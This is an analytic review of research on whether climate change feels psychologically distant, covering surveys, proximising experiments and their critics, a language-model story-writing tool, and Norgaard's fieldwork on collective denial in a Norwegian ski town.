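The most consistent sign of distance in recent surveys is that people expect climate change to harm others more than themselves. The American figures below include results from a March 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, which Verasight reported in *Half of Americans expect personal harm from climate change* (2026) and *Nearly half of Americans say climate change will harm future generations* (2026).

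| Who will be harmed | Yale and George Mason: a moderate amount or a great deal | YouGov: a large amount within 50 years | Verasight: a great deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent personally | 45% | 16% | 18% |
| Their community | 51% | 21% | – |
| The United States | 58% | 34% | – |
| The world | – | 41% | – |
| Future generations | 68% | – | 46% |

The size of the gap depends partly on how much harm people must expect to be counted. In the Verasight poll, the gap was 28 percentage points between the share of people who expected a great deal of harm to future generations and the share who expected a great deal of harm to themselves. It falls to about 15 points if people who expected a moderate amount are included.

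The University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 83 studies with more than 70,000 participants in 17 countries. In 81 of the studies, people rated their own risk from climate change as lower than other people's or lower than average, and 65% of participants overall did so. The gap was larger when people compared themselves with their fellow citizens or humanity in general, and in countries where the climate risk was lower.

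One of the researchers calls this a psychological bias, but the studies did not measure anyone's actual risk. Even within a single country, most people's risk can be below average. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 live on a flood plain and have a 50% chance of serious damage, while the other 80 have a 5% chance. The average risk is 14%, so those 80 people would be right to say that their own risk is below average.

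Direct experience seems to narrow the gap. The only two studies that did not find it were of farmers in China and South Korea whom climate change had already affected. *Experience of extreme weather affects climate change mitigation and adaptation responses* compared people in flooded parts of Britain with a national sample, and found that the flooded group saw a greater threat to themselves and their local area. This is better evidence about what makes climate change feel close than a survey of attitudes alone, because worry about climate change could not have caused the flooding. But the difference could also reflect an accurate judgment of risk, since people who have just been flooded may well live in places that will flood again.

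The University of Gothenburg warns that seeing climate change as a threat mainly to others could delay action. The 2010 British survey gives limited support to this warning. People who expected climate change to have a big impact on people like themselves were more prepared to cut their energy use, but the link shrank by more than half once the researchers controlled for general concern.

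## Experiments that make climate change feel closer, and the reviews of them

In the dozens of experiments that reviewers have examined, messages that present climate change as near rarely had a direct effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. But many of the messages hardly changed how distant climate change felt, so the experiments are a better test of the messages than of whether feeling that climate change is close makes people more willing to act.

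### What the experiments change and measure

In a proximising experiment, researchers randomly assign people to a message that presents climate change as near or to one that presents it as distant. Some add a control group that is told nothing about climate change. Many then ask participants how distant climate change feels, which is called a manipulation check. Finally, they measure outcomes such as worry, intentions, support for policies or, occasionally, behaviour. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the messages caused it, whereas surveys of felt distance cannot establish cause.

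Without a manipulation check, it is hard to tell why a message had no effect. People may have felt closer to climate change and still not wanted to act, or the message may not have made them feel closer.

*A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) found 51 experiments, 45 of them in Western countries. Most told one group about harm that was nearby or soon and the other about harm that was far away or later. For example, one group might read about damage in the United States and the other about damage in Indonesia. Campaigners do much the same. The two stories usually differ in more than distance, because American readers may also know less about Indonesia, or assume that people there are poorer and less able to cope.

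Eight experiments avoided this problem by keeping the event the same and changing only how far off it seemed. In some, people marked the current year on a timeline. The gap between now and a given future year looked shorter on a line that ran to 2085 than on one that ended in 2025. In others, Americans scrolled across a computer map from their home to the Maldives, which seemed closer when the map was zoomed out. The map changed felt distance by 0.27 to 0.45 standard deviations. This design tests the effect of distance more cleanly, but few campaigns could use it.

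A few researchers instead varied how distant a policy was. In one experiment, 3,587 Japanese residents chose between proposals and gave less support to those that were further away in time or space. This result can help governments design policies, but it does not show that people do more when climate change itself feels near.

### The early experiments

*"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) describes the four experiments that had by then tested whether local messages motivate people. None clearly supported the idea. Shwom, Dan and Dietz gave Americans information about regional or national climate trends and found no difference in their support for climate policies. Spence and Pidgeon showed British students a text, a map and photographs of flooding, set either in Britain or in continental Europe, and both groups had the same attitudes to cutting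 emissions. Schoenefeld and McCauley compared local information, global information and no information, and found no overall difference.

The fourth experiment, by Scannell and Gifford, looks more encouraging. Canadians who saw a poster about climate damage in their own area were more engaged with climate change than people who saw no poster, while a poster about global damage made no detectable difference. But the researchers did not compare the local and global posters directly, and one can reach statistical significance while the other narrowly misses it even if they work almost equally well. The global poster was also about rising seas, while some of the local ones were about forest fires or beetle infestations, so the type of damage may have mattered more than where it happened.

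### Fear when climate change is near, scepticism when it is distant

In line with construal level theory, Brügger, Morton and Dessai expected a local message to change what people base their judgments on, not their average willingness to act. They treated fear as a concrete, immediate reaction and scepticism as a set of abstract beliefs about whether climate change is real, dangerous and caused by humans. They therefore expected people to be guided by fear when thinking about climate change nearby and by scepticism when thinking about it far away.

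In their first experiment, 80 psychology students at a British university read about the causes and consequences of climate change. One version of the text mentioned the UK three times, and the other mentioned the whole world instead. The second experiment had 330 participants living in the UK and used a stronger text, which named near or distant places more than 20 times. The local text did not make people more willing to act in either experiment, as measured by average scores on five-point scales.

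| Outcome | First experiment: near | First experiment: distant | Second experiment: near | Second experiment: distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for policies to cut emissions | 3.58 | 3.54 | 3.37 | 3.36 |
| Intention to cut one's own emissions | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.40 | 3.45 |
| Support for policies to adapt to climate change | 3.69 | 3.67 | – | – |
| Intention to adapt | 3.31 | 3.34 | – | – |

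The second experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect. If its two groups were about the same size, the results are compatible with the local text having changed people's intentions by anything from about a 0.2-point drop to a 0.1-point rise.

The first experiment gave some support to the prediction about fear and scepticism. Among students who had read the local text, those who were more afraid thought the risks were more likely. Each additional standard deviation of fear went with a perceived risk 0.34 standard deviations higher. Fear and perceived risk were unrelated among those who had read the global text. Scepticism strongly predicted lower perceived risk after the global text (−0.58) but was unrelated to perceived risk after the local one.

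However, the local group rated risks to the place where they lived, while the global group rated risks to the world. Sceptical beliefs may predict opinions about the world better than opinions about one's own town, whatever people have just read. The results for adaptation policies do not have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions. Scepticism again predicted lower support after the global text (−0.60) but not clearly after the local one (−0.16). It predicted the students' own intentions to cut emissions in both groups.

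In the second experiment, the researchers also randomised fear to test whether it affected people's judgments. Some participants watched a frightening three-minute video, with dramatic music, dead cattle and a car swept away by floodwater. Others watched a calm video of the same length, with a parked car standing in water and sheep on bare ground. The frightening video made people more afraid but did not affect their judgments, whichever text they had read.

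The predicted pattern reappeared only when the researchers used how afraid participants said they were, regardless of which video they had seen. Among participants who read the local text, a difference of one standard deviation in fear went with a difference of 0.37 in intentions to cut emissions, compared with 0.15 among those who read the distant one. The pattern was similar for perceived risk but absent for policy support, and it explained only about 1% of the differences between people. The researchers acknowledge that fear might not be driving these judgments, since people may become afraid because they already think the risk is high.

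So the two experiments are better evidence for the lack of an average effect than for the explanation of it. Other research gives the explanation some support. In several American experiments that Keller and colleagues review, conservatives were less supportive of climate action after reading about distant harm, while reading about nearby harm tended to produce support across the political spectrum. The theory would predict this, because political ideology, like scepticism, is an abstract belief. Experiments that compared images of the past and the future found no such consistent pattern.

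### Messages that do not change felt distance

Even the stronger text in Brügger, Morton and Dessai's second experiment barely made climate change feel closer. The two groups differed in felt distance by about 0.2 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Describing climate harm as near or distant does not always change how distant it feels. Keller and colleagues found 23 experiments that described near or distant harm and checked whether the description had changed felt distance or abstract thinking. The description did so on every intended dimension in 13 experiments and on only some in another seven. Some of the changes were very small. In one experiment with 1,282 Americans, the message accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in how far away climate change felt.

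Recent experiments still have not reliably made climate change feel closer. In *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026) tried to make it feel closer both socially and in time, and to test whether that closeness leads to action. Both kinds of message affected felt distance inconsistently, which makes any effect of closeness on action difficult to test. The messages in *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* did not significantly change felt distance.

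That second project also produced a result that fits poorly with construal level theory, which predicts that values matter more when something feels distant. Among 472 participants, valuing the welfare of others and of nature predicted intentions to cut emissions more strongly in those who already felt close to climate change. The analysis was exploratory and the effect was small, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

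A short text may do so little partly because people do not keep to the perspective it gives them. Someone who reads about drought in Africa, for example, can easily start thinking about last summer at home. Keller and colleagues describe interviews with 32 Swiss residents who had just read about either local or global impacts. The interviewees switched between perspectives and adjusted what they read to fit what they already believed.

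### The As-If Machine

Research on other topics has produced a more powerful way to make an event feel close. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool that uses a language model to help people imagine how an event would affect their own lives. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The tool then writes the opening of a story in which the event happens to them and suggests short continuations as they write the rest.

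The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. One group used the tool to write about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to the grants that train specialists. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. In both experiments, one comparison group read an expert's story on the same topic, and another used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the group that wrote about the topic scored than each comparison group.

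| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The tool increased closeness by almost the same amount in both experiments but changed attitudes much more in one than the other. Similarly, people who read the expert's story on science funding felt about 0.44 standard deviations closer to the issue than people who wrote about something unrelated (calculated by subtracting one row from another), yet they were no more supportive of science funding.

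The difference between the topics may partly come from how the researchers measured attitudes. They used two questions in the first experiment and seven sliders in the second, partly so that people who were already supportive could still move up the scale. They had also expected a larger effect for satellites, which divide people less along political lines.

Neither topic is climate change, and the researchers did not measure what participants did afterward. But the results show that people can come to feel much closer to a problem without reliably changing their minds about what should be done. Among people who knew little about science funding, the tool raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but it had almost no effect among those who knew more. On climate change, people may respond more like the second group, because most have heard a great deal about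 it and many have settled opinions.

### Why people may resist a local threat

In their review *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015) argue that a local message can succeed, do nothing or backfire, depending on who receives it. They give two of their reasons as construal level theory and the point that people do not always care most about where they live. A person with deep roots in a town may want to protect it from flooding, but someone who has just moved there may not, and a frequent traveller may care more about the planet as a whole. People with no attachment to a place will probably ignore a threat to it.

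The review also argues that a local message may fail because people care. Learning that climate change threatens their home and family is unpleasant, and people can relieve that feeling by cutting emissions or preparing for the damage. But if they think those steps are too difficult or won't help, they may avoid the subject, question the science or say that governments and companies should deal with it.

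Keller and colleagues report some evidence of such a mixed reaction, from a further analysis of the 330-participant experiment in Brügger's earlier work. The local text increased perceived risk, which went with greater willingness to act, but people also disliked the text more, which went with less willingness. These two effects could cancel out and leave average willingness unchanged. Overwhelming fear is a less likely explanation here, because the local text did not make people more afraid or less confident that they could do something.

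Studies of people who have experienced extreme weather have had mixed results, according to Brügger and colleagues' 2015 review. One found that Britons who had recently been through a flood were more willing to save energy, but others found no such effect. The results are more consistent for people who believe that climate change caused what happened to them. This again makes it hard to separate the effect of closeness from that of belief, since people who already accept climate change are more likely to attribute a flood to it.

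### The 2023 review

The 2023 review by van Valkengoed and colleagues is the most direct challenge to proximising. It covered opinion polls, experiments, and studies of the link between psychological distance and action.

The first conclusion draws on 27 opinion polls. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that in 12 of them, a consistent majority thought climate change was already happening, or would be within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. Other polls asked about its effects on daily life. In one of these, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said they had noticed some. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the psychologist Ben Newell notes that as early as 1997, almost half of Americans in a poll thought climate change had already begun.

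These figures are evidence against the claim that most people see climate change as remote, but they do not show that everyone feels close to it. The 12 polls are fewer than half of the 27. In a British poll, only 21% of people said climate change had already affected them significantly. Two international polls, covering 100,000 people in 121 countries, found that 41% considered it a very serious problem in their own country. People can believe that climate change has begun where they live and still think it hardly matters to them.

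The review found mixed evidence on whether people who see climate change as distant do less about it. Reynolds reports that some studies linked greater distance to less action and less support for climate policies, others found no link, and a few found the opposite. Keller and colleagues found similarly mixed results in 25 questionnaire studies. One of these, with more than 9,000 people in Germany and the United States, suggests that the link depends on a policy's cost. People who saw climate change as a current problem were more supportive of climate policy in general, but not of measures aimed at meat and petrol cars.

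Distance can also affect people in opposite ways. In a Canadian study that Keller and colleagues describe, 25 people decided how to divide climate funds between countries. Some gave more to nearby countries because they identified with the people there, and others gave more to the furthest one because it seemed the most vulnerable. If both reactions are common, they will partly cancel out in an average. "Does not necessarily do less" is therefore a fair summary, but it doesn't mean that distance makes no difference. In the Australian surveys described earlier, people who felt more distant were clearly less willing to make sacrifices.

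Van Valkengoed and colleagues also examined 30 experimental studies. Newell reports that they found very little evidence that changing how distant climate change feels increases climate action. For example, people who watched videos about local damage did not differ in their intentions from people who watched videos about damage elsewhere.

The idea became popular despite this thin evidence. Van Valkengoed told Grist that researchers often wrongly cite the British survey by Spence and colleagues as showing that most people saw climate change as distant, when more than half of respondents expected effects in their own area. Critics of proximising have misread the same survey. The 2015 review by Brügger and colleagues says that people who saw climate change as distant were more motivated to act, but the survey linked greater willingness to act only to the belief that developing countries would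 suffer most.

### How the other reviews compare

Reviewers had urged caution for years before 2023. Newell, who co-wrote a 2015 review with McDonald and Chai, recalls that he and his colleagues had already warned against relying too heavily on psychological distance. Brügger, Morton and Dessai cite that review to support the idea that presenting climate change as distant and abstract may sometimes work better than presenting it as local. The other 2015 review, by Brügger, Dessai and colleagues, advised communicators to find out when making climate change feel closer works, rather than abandon the approach.

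These early reviewers had few experiments to draw on. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues knew of only three, so they based much of their argument on psychological theory and research on other threats. By 2022, Keller and colleagues had examined 84 studies, including the 51 experiments. They found that even messages that reduced felt distance rarely affected behaviour or policy support directly, although some seemed to work indirectly by increasing concern or perceived risk. By their count, only three of the experiments that found stronger intentions after a message presenting climate change as close had also shown that the message changed felt distance.

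Keller and colleagues did not average the results, because the studies defined and measured distance in too many ways. "Near" could mean a neighbourhood, a region or a country, and "the distant future" could be ten years away or the end of the century. They concluded that researchers should stop looking for a single psychological distance from climate change and instead study particular cases, such as where people think the damage will occur or when a policy will take effect.

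Van Valkengoed and colleagues went further and advised policymakers not to assume that distance is a major barrier. Newell agrees and says it is time to move on from the idea. He suggests making climate-friendly choices cheaper and easier, and persuading people that they can take effective action. He had criticised the idea long before the 2023 review, so his support is not an independent check on it, but the evidence that Keller and colleagues gathered separately supports the same conclusion.

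### Replies to the critics

A defender of proximising can reply that most experiments have not tested it fairly. Suppose a text reduces felt distance by 0.2 standard deviations, as in Brügger, Morton and Dessai's second experiment. In the two surveys in *Climate Change From a Distance*, felt distance correlated at −0.30 and −0.50 with willingness to make sacrifices. Even if distance caused all of that correlation, the text should increase willingness by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.30 and 0.2 × 0.50). An experiment would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger of these effects, and Brügger, Morton and Dessai's had 330 in total.

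This reply is a good defence of closeness, but a weaker defence of proximising as a strategy. Campaigners, like experimenters, have to rely on short texts and videos, which will not achieve much if they hardly change how distant people feel. Small samples also cannot explain why the closeness message in the 63-country experiment described earlier did not lead people to do more of the tree-planting task.

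Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, view the same experiment more favourably. They point out that the message that increased policy support most also reduced a kind of distance, by connecting people with future generations. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to change beliefs or win support for policies, but weaker if the aim is to change people's own behaviour.

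Another defence is that there may be a ceiling effect. If most people already see climate change as near, a local message can't make it feel much nearer, and its failure doesn't show that it would fail with people who still see the problem as remote. The As-If Machine experiments fit this explanation, since the tool mainly made climate change feel closer to people who would otherwise have felt that it had little to do with them. But anyone who makes this defence has to accept the critics' main point, that distance is not what holds most people back. Willingness to act also had room to rise in Brügger, Morton and Dessai's experiments, where average scores were between 3.3 and 3.7 out of 5.

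Most of the experiments also rely on what people say they will do. Nobel and Hiscox observed real behaviour in a field experiment with 12,985 Australian homeowners in areas prone to wildfire. A bank emailed them advice on protecting their property, and half of the emails named the recipient's suburb. Of the people whose email named their suburb, 0.96% clicked the link for more information, compared with 0.48% of the others.

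Doubling the response at almost no cost is useful, but it amounted to 31 extra clicks from nearly 6,500 people. The researchers had planned to use visits to the web page as a main outcome but switched to clicks because the data on visits were incomplete, although visits also increased. People who clicked did not necessarily go on to clear their gutters, and a familiar place name may have caught their attention without making fire feel any closer. The advice was also about protecting one's own home, which benefits the person who does the work, whereas almost all of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to others.

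Proximising may still work for particular groups. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* asked 700 Republicans to respond to descriptions of natural disasters that varied in several ways. Disasters that affected people in their own social group made their attitudes to climate change 2 to 5 percentage points more favourable, while distance in space, time and likelihood generally made no difference. This suggests that they respond more to who is suffering than to where, so a campaign aimed at conservatives may do better to emphasise social closeness than local effects.

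Researchers who test many subgroups will find some effects by chance, so a result like this needs repeating. The same caution applies to a Canadian experiment by Soliman and colleagues, with 147 students, which combined making the future seem closer with a message about social norms, or what other people do. According to *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, another systematic review, neither encouraged sustainable behaviour by itself. Students who received both said they were more willing to act, and reported having done more over the following weeks.

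If that result holds up, people may need to feel that climate change is near and also see that others are doing something about it. Newell raises a related worry that communicators who keep saying the public sees climate change as remote could lead people to believe that their neighbours see it that way, and someone who thinks nobody else is concerned may see little point in acting. He does not test this.

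## Fieldwork in a Norwegian town that knew and did not act

In the winter of 2000–01, a Norwegian ski town had no snow until late January, and many residents suspected climate change. A campaign message could hardly have made the problem feel closer, but local political and environmental groups did not discuss climate change at the meetings Kari Marie Norgaard attended while living there. She concluded that residents were helping one another not to think about it. Her study, the founding work on socially organized denial, is good evidence that people knew about climate change and rarely talked about it seriously, but much weaker evidence about why.

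### The winter without snow

Norgaard calls the town "Bygdaby", from the Norwegian words for a rural district and a city. She puts its population at about 14,000 and describes a year of research, from June 2000 to mid-2001. The climate researcher Mike Hulme, in *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'* (2026), reports a population of about 12,000 and ten months of research. Norgaard said in one interview that she arrived in November, so she may have spent only part of the year in the town.

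Temperatures in the area were above the 30-year average by 4°C in October, 5°C in November and 1.5°C in December. The first snow came about two months late. The ski resort opened on 26 December with a single 1,200-metre run of artificial snow between bare rocks and trees. Crews had worked around the clock for 14 days to make it, and the owner had spent 17 million kroner (about $1.8 million) on equipment that year. About three dozen employees started their winter jobs late, and a taxi driver told Norgaard that a shorter season also hurt hotels, shops and taxis. The lake did not freeze hard enough for ice fishing, and a woman walking on it fell through and drowned.

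Norgaard accepts that one odd winter may or may not be evidence of climate change, but it mattered for her study that residents made the connection. They shook their heads about the weather and used the Norwegian word for climate change. Eirik, a county employee in his early fifties, said the climate was totally different from that of his childhood, and linked this to rising levels of greenhouse gases and to famine in Africa. A local politician doubted that humans were responsible but thought it wiser not to take the risk. One person told Norgaard he was not concerned, but she met nobody who dismissed the issue as insignificant.

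Between 1 November and 31 January, Norgaard counted 34 stories about climate change in Norway's three largest newspapers. But she found no discussion of it in the local paper or at the political, volunteer and environmental groups' strategy meetings she attended. Hulme's summary of her work differs slightly, since he says that both local and national papers linked the warm winter to global warming. He adds that residents did not write letters to the editor about it, pressure politicians or use less fossil fuel.

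### Why Norway, and whom she interviewed

Norgaard is a third-generation Norwegian-American who speaks the language and had lived in Norway as a teenager. She also chose the country for a methodological reason. In the United States, people might do nothing about climate change because they lack information, think the science is disputed, have no time or money to spare, or ignore politics. She considered each of these explanations much weaker in Norway, which was rich, had redistributed its wealth for fifty years, was politically active, and tied with Japan for the world's highest newspaper readership. Skeptical Science's *Living in Denial in Norway*, a 2013 review of her book, adds that rural Norwegians had seen relatively little of the organised misinformation that reached Americans.

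This is a sound use of a single case. If people with so many advantages still do not respond, ignorance and poverty cannot be the whole explanation. But the choice of Norway does not show which of the remaining explanations is correct.

Norgaard interviewed 46 people, 21 women and 25 men, from teenagers to people over 60. They included farmers, students, businesspeople and retired shopkeepers, and came from six of the nine political parties active in the town. Each interview lasted one to two hours. She asked first about the biggest challenges facing the community, the country and the world. People often did not mention global warming, so she then asked about the strange weather. After that, she asked whether they thought the climate was changing, whether they talked about it with friends, and whether Norwegians had a responsibility to do something.

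### The double reality

A student told Norgaard that "you have the knowledge, but you live in a completely different world." A teacher, Kjersti, described the same split as a skill that people learn: "We live in one way, and we think in another."

Norgaard described this by adapting an idea from Robert Jay Lifton's work with Hiroshima survivors. Lifton found people so shocked that they could not respond rationally to the world around them, and called their condition "psychic numbing". He later argued that everyone in the nuclear age experiences some of it. People know that they and everyone they love could die at any moment, yet they carry on with their routines as though the threat did not exist, which Lifton called the absurdity of the double life.

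Norgaard uses the term "double reality" to describe how residents create a sense of normal life together while knowing about melting ice and future weather. She differs from Lifton mainly in asking how neighbours collectively keep life feeling normal, whereas he described what the threat of extinction does to people's minds.

The split alone does not show that a community organised it, because people can produce such a split on their own. *Enlightened false consciousness*, an article that draws heavily on Norgaard's study, points out that everyone knows they will die and puts the thought aside because death does not seem imminent.

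### Why residents preferred not to think about it

Norgaard published two articles about Bygdaby in 2006. The one about emotions, *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, takes its title from the words of a man who held his hands in front of his eyes as he spoke. It argues that people avoided thinking about climate change partly because thinking about it made them feel afraid, helpless and guilty, and threatened their sense of who they were.

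In *Cognitive and Behavioral Challenges in Responding to Climate Change*, a World Bank paper, Norgaard (2009) describes Bjorn, a father in his thirties, who said that in a hundred years it might not be possible to live on earth. Norgaard calls this a threat to "ontological security", the sociologist Anthony Giddens's term for people's confidence that they and the world around them will continue much as they are. Liv, in her late sixties, sounded helpless rather than frightened when she said, "We must take it as it comes."

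Eirik felt guilty about driving and flying. He knew he should do less of both, but he wanted his wife and children to have the same pleasures as their friends, and thought that cutting back might strain his relationship with them. His answer supports a social explanation better than most of the other answers do, because he gives other people's expectations as a reason for not acting. He also talked about the conflict quite openly when asked.

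### Stories that made Norway look innocent

Norgaard describes two ways residents distanced themselves from climate change: through cultural norms, and through stories that gave disturbing facts a more comfortable meaning.

Norgaard calls the first kind of story selective interpretation, which means giving events whatever meaning produces the feelings one wants. Her example is "mythic Norway", a picture of Norwegians as simple, humble and egalitarian people who live close to nature. The government, advertisers and people in Bygdaby all used this image. She argues that it drew attention away from the oil sales that made Norway rich. But she does not show that those who liked the image most thought least about oil, and people may describe themselves as nature lovers simply because they ski every weekend.

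Perspectival selectivity means choosing an angle from which one's own part looks small. Residents said that "Norway is a little land", that Norwegians had been poor until recently, and that "Amerika" was far worse. National newspapers often reported that the United States produced 25% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions with 4% of its population. Norgaard objects that the contrast in emissions per person is much smaller.

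Norgaard is right that it is smaller, but it does not disappear. Going by the newspapers' figures, the average American emitted about six times the world average. Skeptical Science puts Norwegians at about twice the world average, although its figure is from a decade later. An American would then have emitted roughly three times as much as a Norwegian. Norgaard's stronger point is about oil, because Norway's own emissions don't include the oil and gas it sells for other countries to burn. Skeptical Science estimates that Norway produced about 150 barrels of oil per person each year, more than Saudi Arabia.

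A claim to virtue presents a harmful act as serving the opposite purpose. The phrase also comes from Lifton's work on Nazi doctors who described killing prisoners as a compassionate way to stop disease from spreading. Norgaard applies it to the Norwegian government's case for building two gas-fired power plants. The plants would raise Norway's emissions, but the government said that selling the electricity abroad would reduce emissions overall, since gas produces less carbon dioxide than coal.

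That argument might be correct. Total emissions would fall if Norwegian gas power replaced coal power in another country, and rise if people used it in addition to the coal. Norgaard does not establish which would have happened. She quotes a criticism from the researchers Eivind Hovden and Gard Lindseth that the plants would make it harder for Norway to meet its own international obligations, which is true in either case.

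Her other example is easier to criticise. In 1996 a forum that included the government and the petroleum industry concluded, in effect, that Norway should produce more oil. It argued that Norwegian production was cleaner than other countries', and that cutting it would raise the price of oil and make coal more competitive. But a higher price would also lead some people to use less oil.

Norgaard's evidence for both claims in this article comes from accounts of national policy. It shows how officials justified expanding oil and gas production, but reveals little about how often people in Bygdaby used the same arguments.

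### What people learned to notice

Norgaard took the idea of norms of attention from Eviatar Zerubavel. People growing up in a group learn from it what to notice and what to tactfully overlook, much as they learn manners. For example, they learn whether feeding the dog should come before worrying about feeding the homeless.

In Bygdaby, the norms of time directed attention to the past. Stone markers commemorated the town's conversion to Christianity and a wartime camp of Russian soldiers, and residents kept up traditional food, clothing and dialect. They joked that they had eyes in the backs of their heads. Norgaard found that it was much more normal there to think about the town 200 years ago than 20 years ahead. One man told her that tradition was an anchoring point when times were changing. Some of the traditions, however, were recent, including many of the local costume designs.

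The norms of space directed attention to the local area and then to the nation. People in Bygdaby paid more attention to events in northern Norway than to events in Rome, which is about as far away, or in Denmark, which is much closer. One resident, Soren, criticised this habit, comparing it to pulling a traditional woollen hat down over one's shoulders to avoid seeing what was happening outside Norway.

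These norms would make it harder to think about a global problem whose worst effects lie in the future. Norgaard also considers them a form of power, following the political theorist Steven Lukes. Lukes argued that the most effective control prevents people from having grievances by shaping what they regard as normal.

But residents did care about some problems beyond the town. In a passage from her book that Hulme quotes, Norgaard praises their sincere concern for the wider world and says they were engaged in "so much political activity on its behalf." One of the young women she interviewed worked against racism. A general preference for local matters therefore cannot fully explain why residents neglected climate change.

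### What people could feel and say

Norms of emotion are rules about which feelings people may show, and where. In Bygdaby, people were supposed to be optimistic, tough and in control. *Enlightened false consciousness* cites a primary school teacher who told Norgaard that she was a pessimist but could not allow herself to be one in front of young people.

Feeling afraid or helpless broke these rules, so residents controlled both feelings by limiting how much they read or heard about climate change, avoiding thinking too far ahead, and concentrating on something they could do. A review of Norgaard's book for the Society of Environmental Journalists gives diligent recycling as an example of the last. Recycling is worth doing, but on Norgaard's account it can also reassure people enough that they don't look for more effective action.

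Norms governed what people could talk about. Small talk was supposed to be light, so a neighbour might remark on the missing snow but not ask what would happen to the town's farms. In local politics, according to *Enlightened false consciousness*, people were not supposed to take a stand on anything the town could not deal with itself.

The rule about politics has a practical purpose, since a council that debated every global problem would get little done. The rule would keep climate change off the agenda even if nobody found the subject upsetting. Norgaard's explanation would be stronger if residents had also avoided local decisions about climate change, such as how to heat public buildings or how the town would manage with fewer skiers.

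### Whether silence protects oil income

Norgaard argues that this silence served Norway's economic interests. The country had tripled its oil and gas production in ten years. It had promised under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to keep its greenhouse gas emissions within 1% of their 1990 level, but by 2001 its carbon dioxide emissions had risen 20%, from 35.2 to 42.4 million tonnes. In her view, ordinary residents helped legitimise this by not talking seriously about climate change, even beside a lake that had not frozen properly.

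Norgaard offers little evidence that the money caused the silence. Silence plausibly made expansion politically easier, but a habit can benefit people without existing for that reason. Bygdaby's residents also had conflicting financial interests. They shared in the national oil wealth through the welfare state, but many earned their living from snow, which gave them a reason to raise the alarm.

Comparing countries would help separate these explanations. If oil income causes silence, people should be more silent where they depend on it more. Yet most Americans also told the Yale and George Mason researchers that they rarely or never discuss global warming, and the United States produces much less oil per person than Norway. Norgaard could reply that every rich country depends on burning fossil fuels. That is true, but it is a broader claim than the one about Norway's oil income, and harder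 to test because there is no rich country without that dependence to compare against.

### Distance as something people create

Norgaard largely reverses the usual account of psychological distance, in which people ignore climate change because it feels remote. In Bygdaby, events that counted as "close" seemed more real, but what counted as close was a matter of custom, so northern Norway could seem nearer than Denmark. Climate change felt remote partly because residents had ways of keeping it remote. In the University of Sydney's *Implicatory denial* (2017), she writes that social and economic factors sustain the psychological barriers that lead people to "distance themselves" from it.

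The winter partly supports Norgaard, because residents did not discuss climate change seriously or organise a response even when it was affecting their own town, jobs and favourite sport. She says the warm weather and missing snow made scientists' predictions feel "closer to home, more real".

The clearest example of someone creating distance comes from another Norwegian study, in which Ann Nilsen asked young people about the environment and the future. Norgaard quotes a young woman who said she had a guilty conscience about people in poorer countries, and for that reason tried not to think about such things and to "keep it at a distance". In her case, at least, the discomfort came before the distance.

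If people create distance in this way, a message about local flooding can bring the problem closer only until they push it away again. This might help explain why short texts have so little effect on how distant climate change feels, and why the Swiss interviewees described by Keller and colleagues kept switching between local and global perspectives.

But Norgaard has not shown that distance is only a result of denial. She lists the feeling that the future is vague and distant among the barriers to action, and says that Norway's wealth will protect its people long after poorer countries have begun to suffer. Some of the distance Norwegians felt was therefore accurate. Distance and avoidance may also reinforce each other, because a problem that seems remote is easier not to discuss, and it seems more remote when nobody discusses it. One winter of fieldwork in one town cannot show which came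 first.

### Whether anyone can test for denial

Norgaard admits she cannot prove that denial is why people in Bygdaby failed to respond. People rarely notice when they stop thinking about something, so they cannot report it reliably. Her formal claim is only that denial explains the lack of response "at least partially".

The way Norgaard chose interviewees makes it harder to generalise from what they said. She looked for a variety of backgrounds and sometimes asked people to suggest someone who disagreed with them. But she also selected people for their knowledge of local environmental politics, culture or history, their ability to express their views and their rapport with her. They were probably better informed about climate change than their neighbours, and perhaps more worried. They also knew that an American researcher was asking what responsibility Norwegians had, so some may have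 expressed more guilt than they usually felt. Her observations of public meetings do not have this problem, so her finding of silence is more secure than her findings from the interviews.

She had no comparison group either. A similar town where people did respond to the warm winter would have supported her theory if its norms were different, and counted against it if they were much the same. Her later work in the United States found the same gap between knowledge and action, but because most people there did little too, it cannot show what leads people to act.

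A more basic objection is that nothing could count as evidence against denial, because residents who say they are worried and do nothing can be called in denial, and those who say they are not worried may be suppressing the worry. Norgaard comes close to making both arguments. She describes the people of Bygdaby as deeply concerned, but also cites the national fall in worry described earlier, which left under 10% of Norwegians "very much worried" by 2001, the year her fieldwork ended. An obvious alternative explanation is that most people in Bygdaby, like most Norwegians, were only moderately worried and behaved accordingly.

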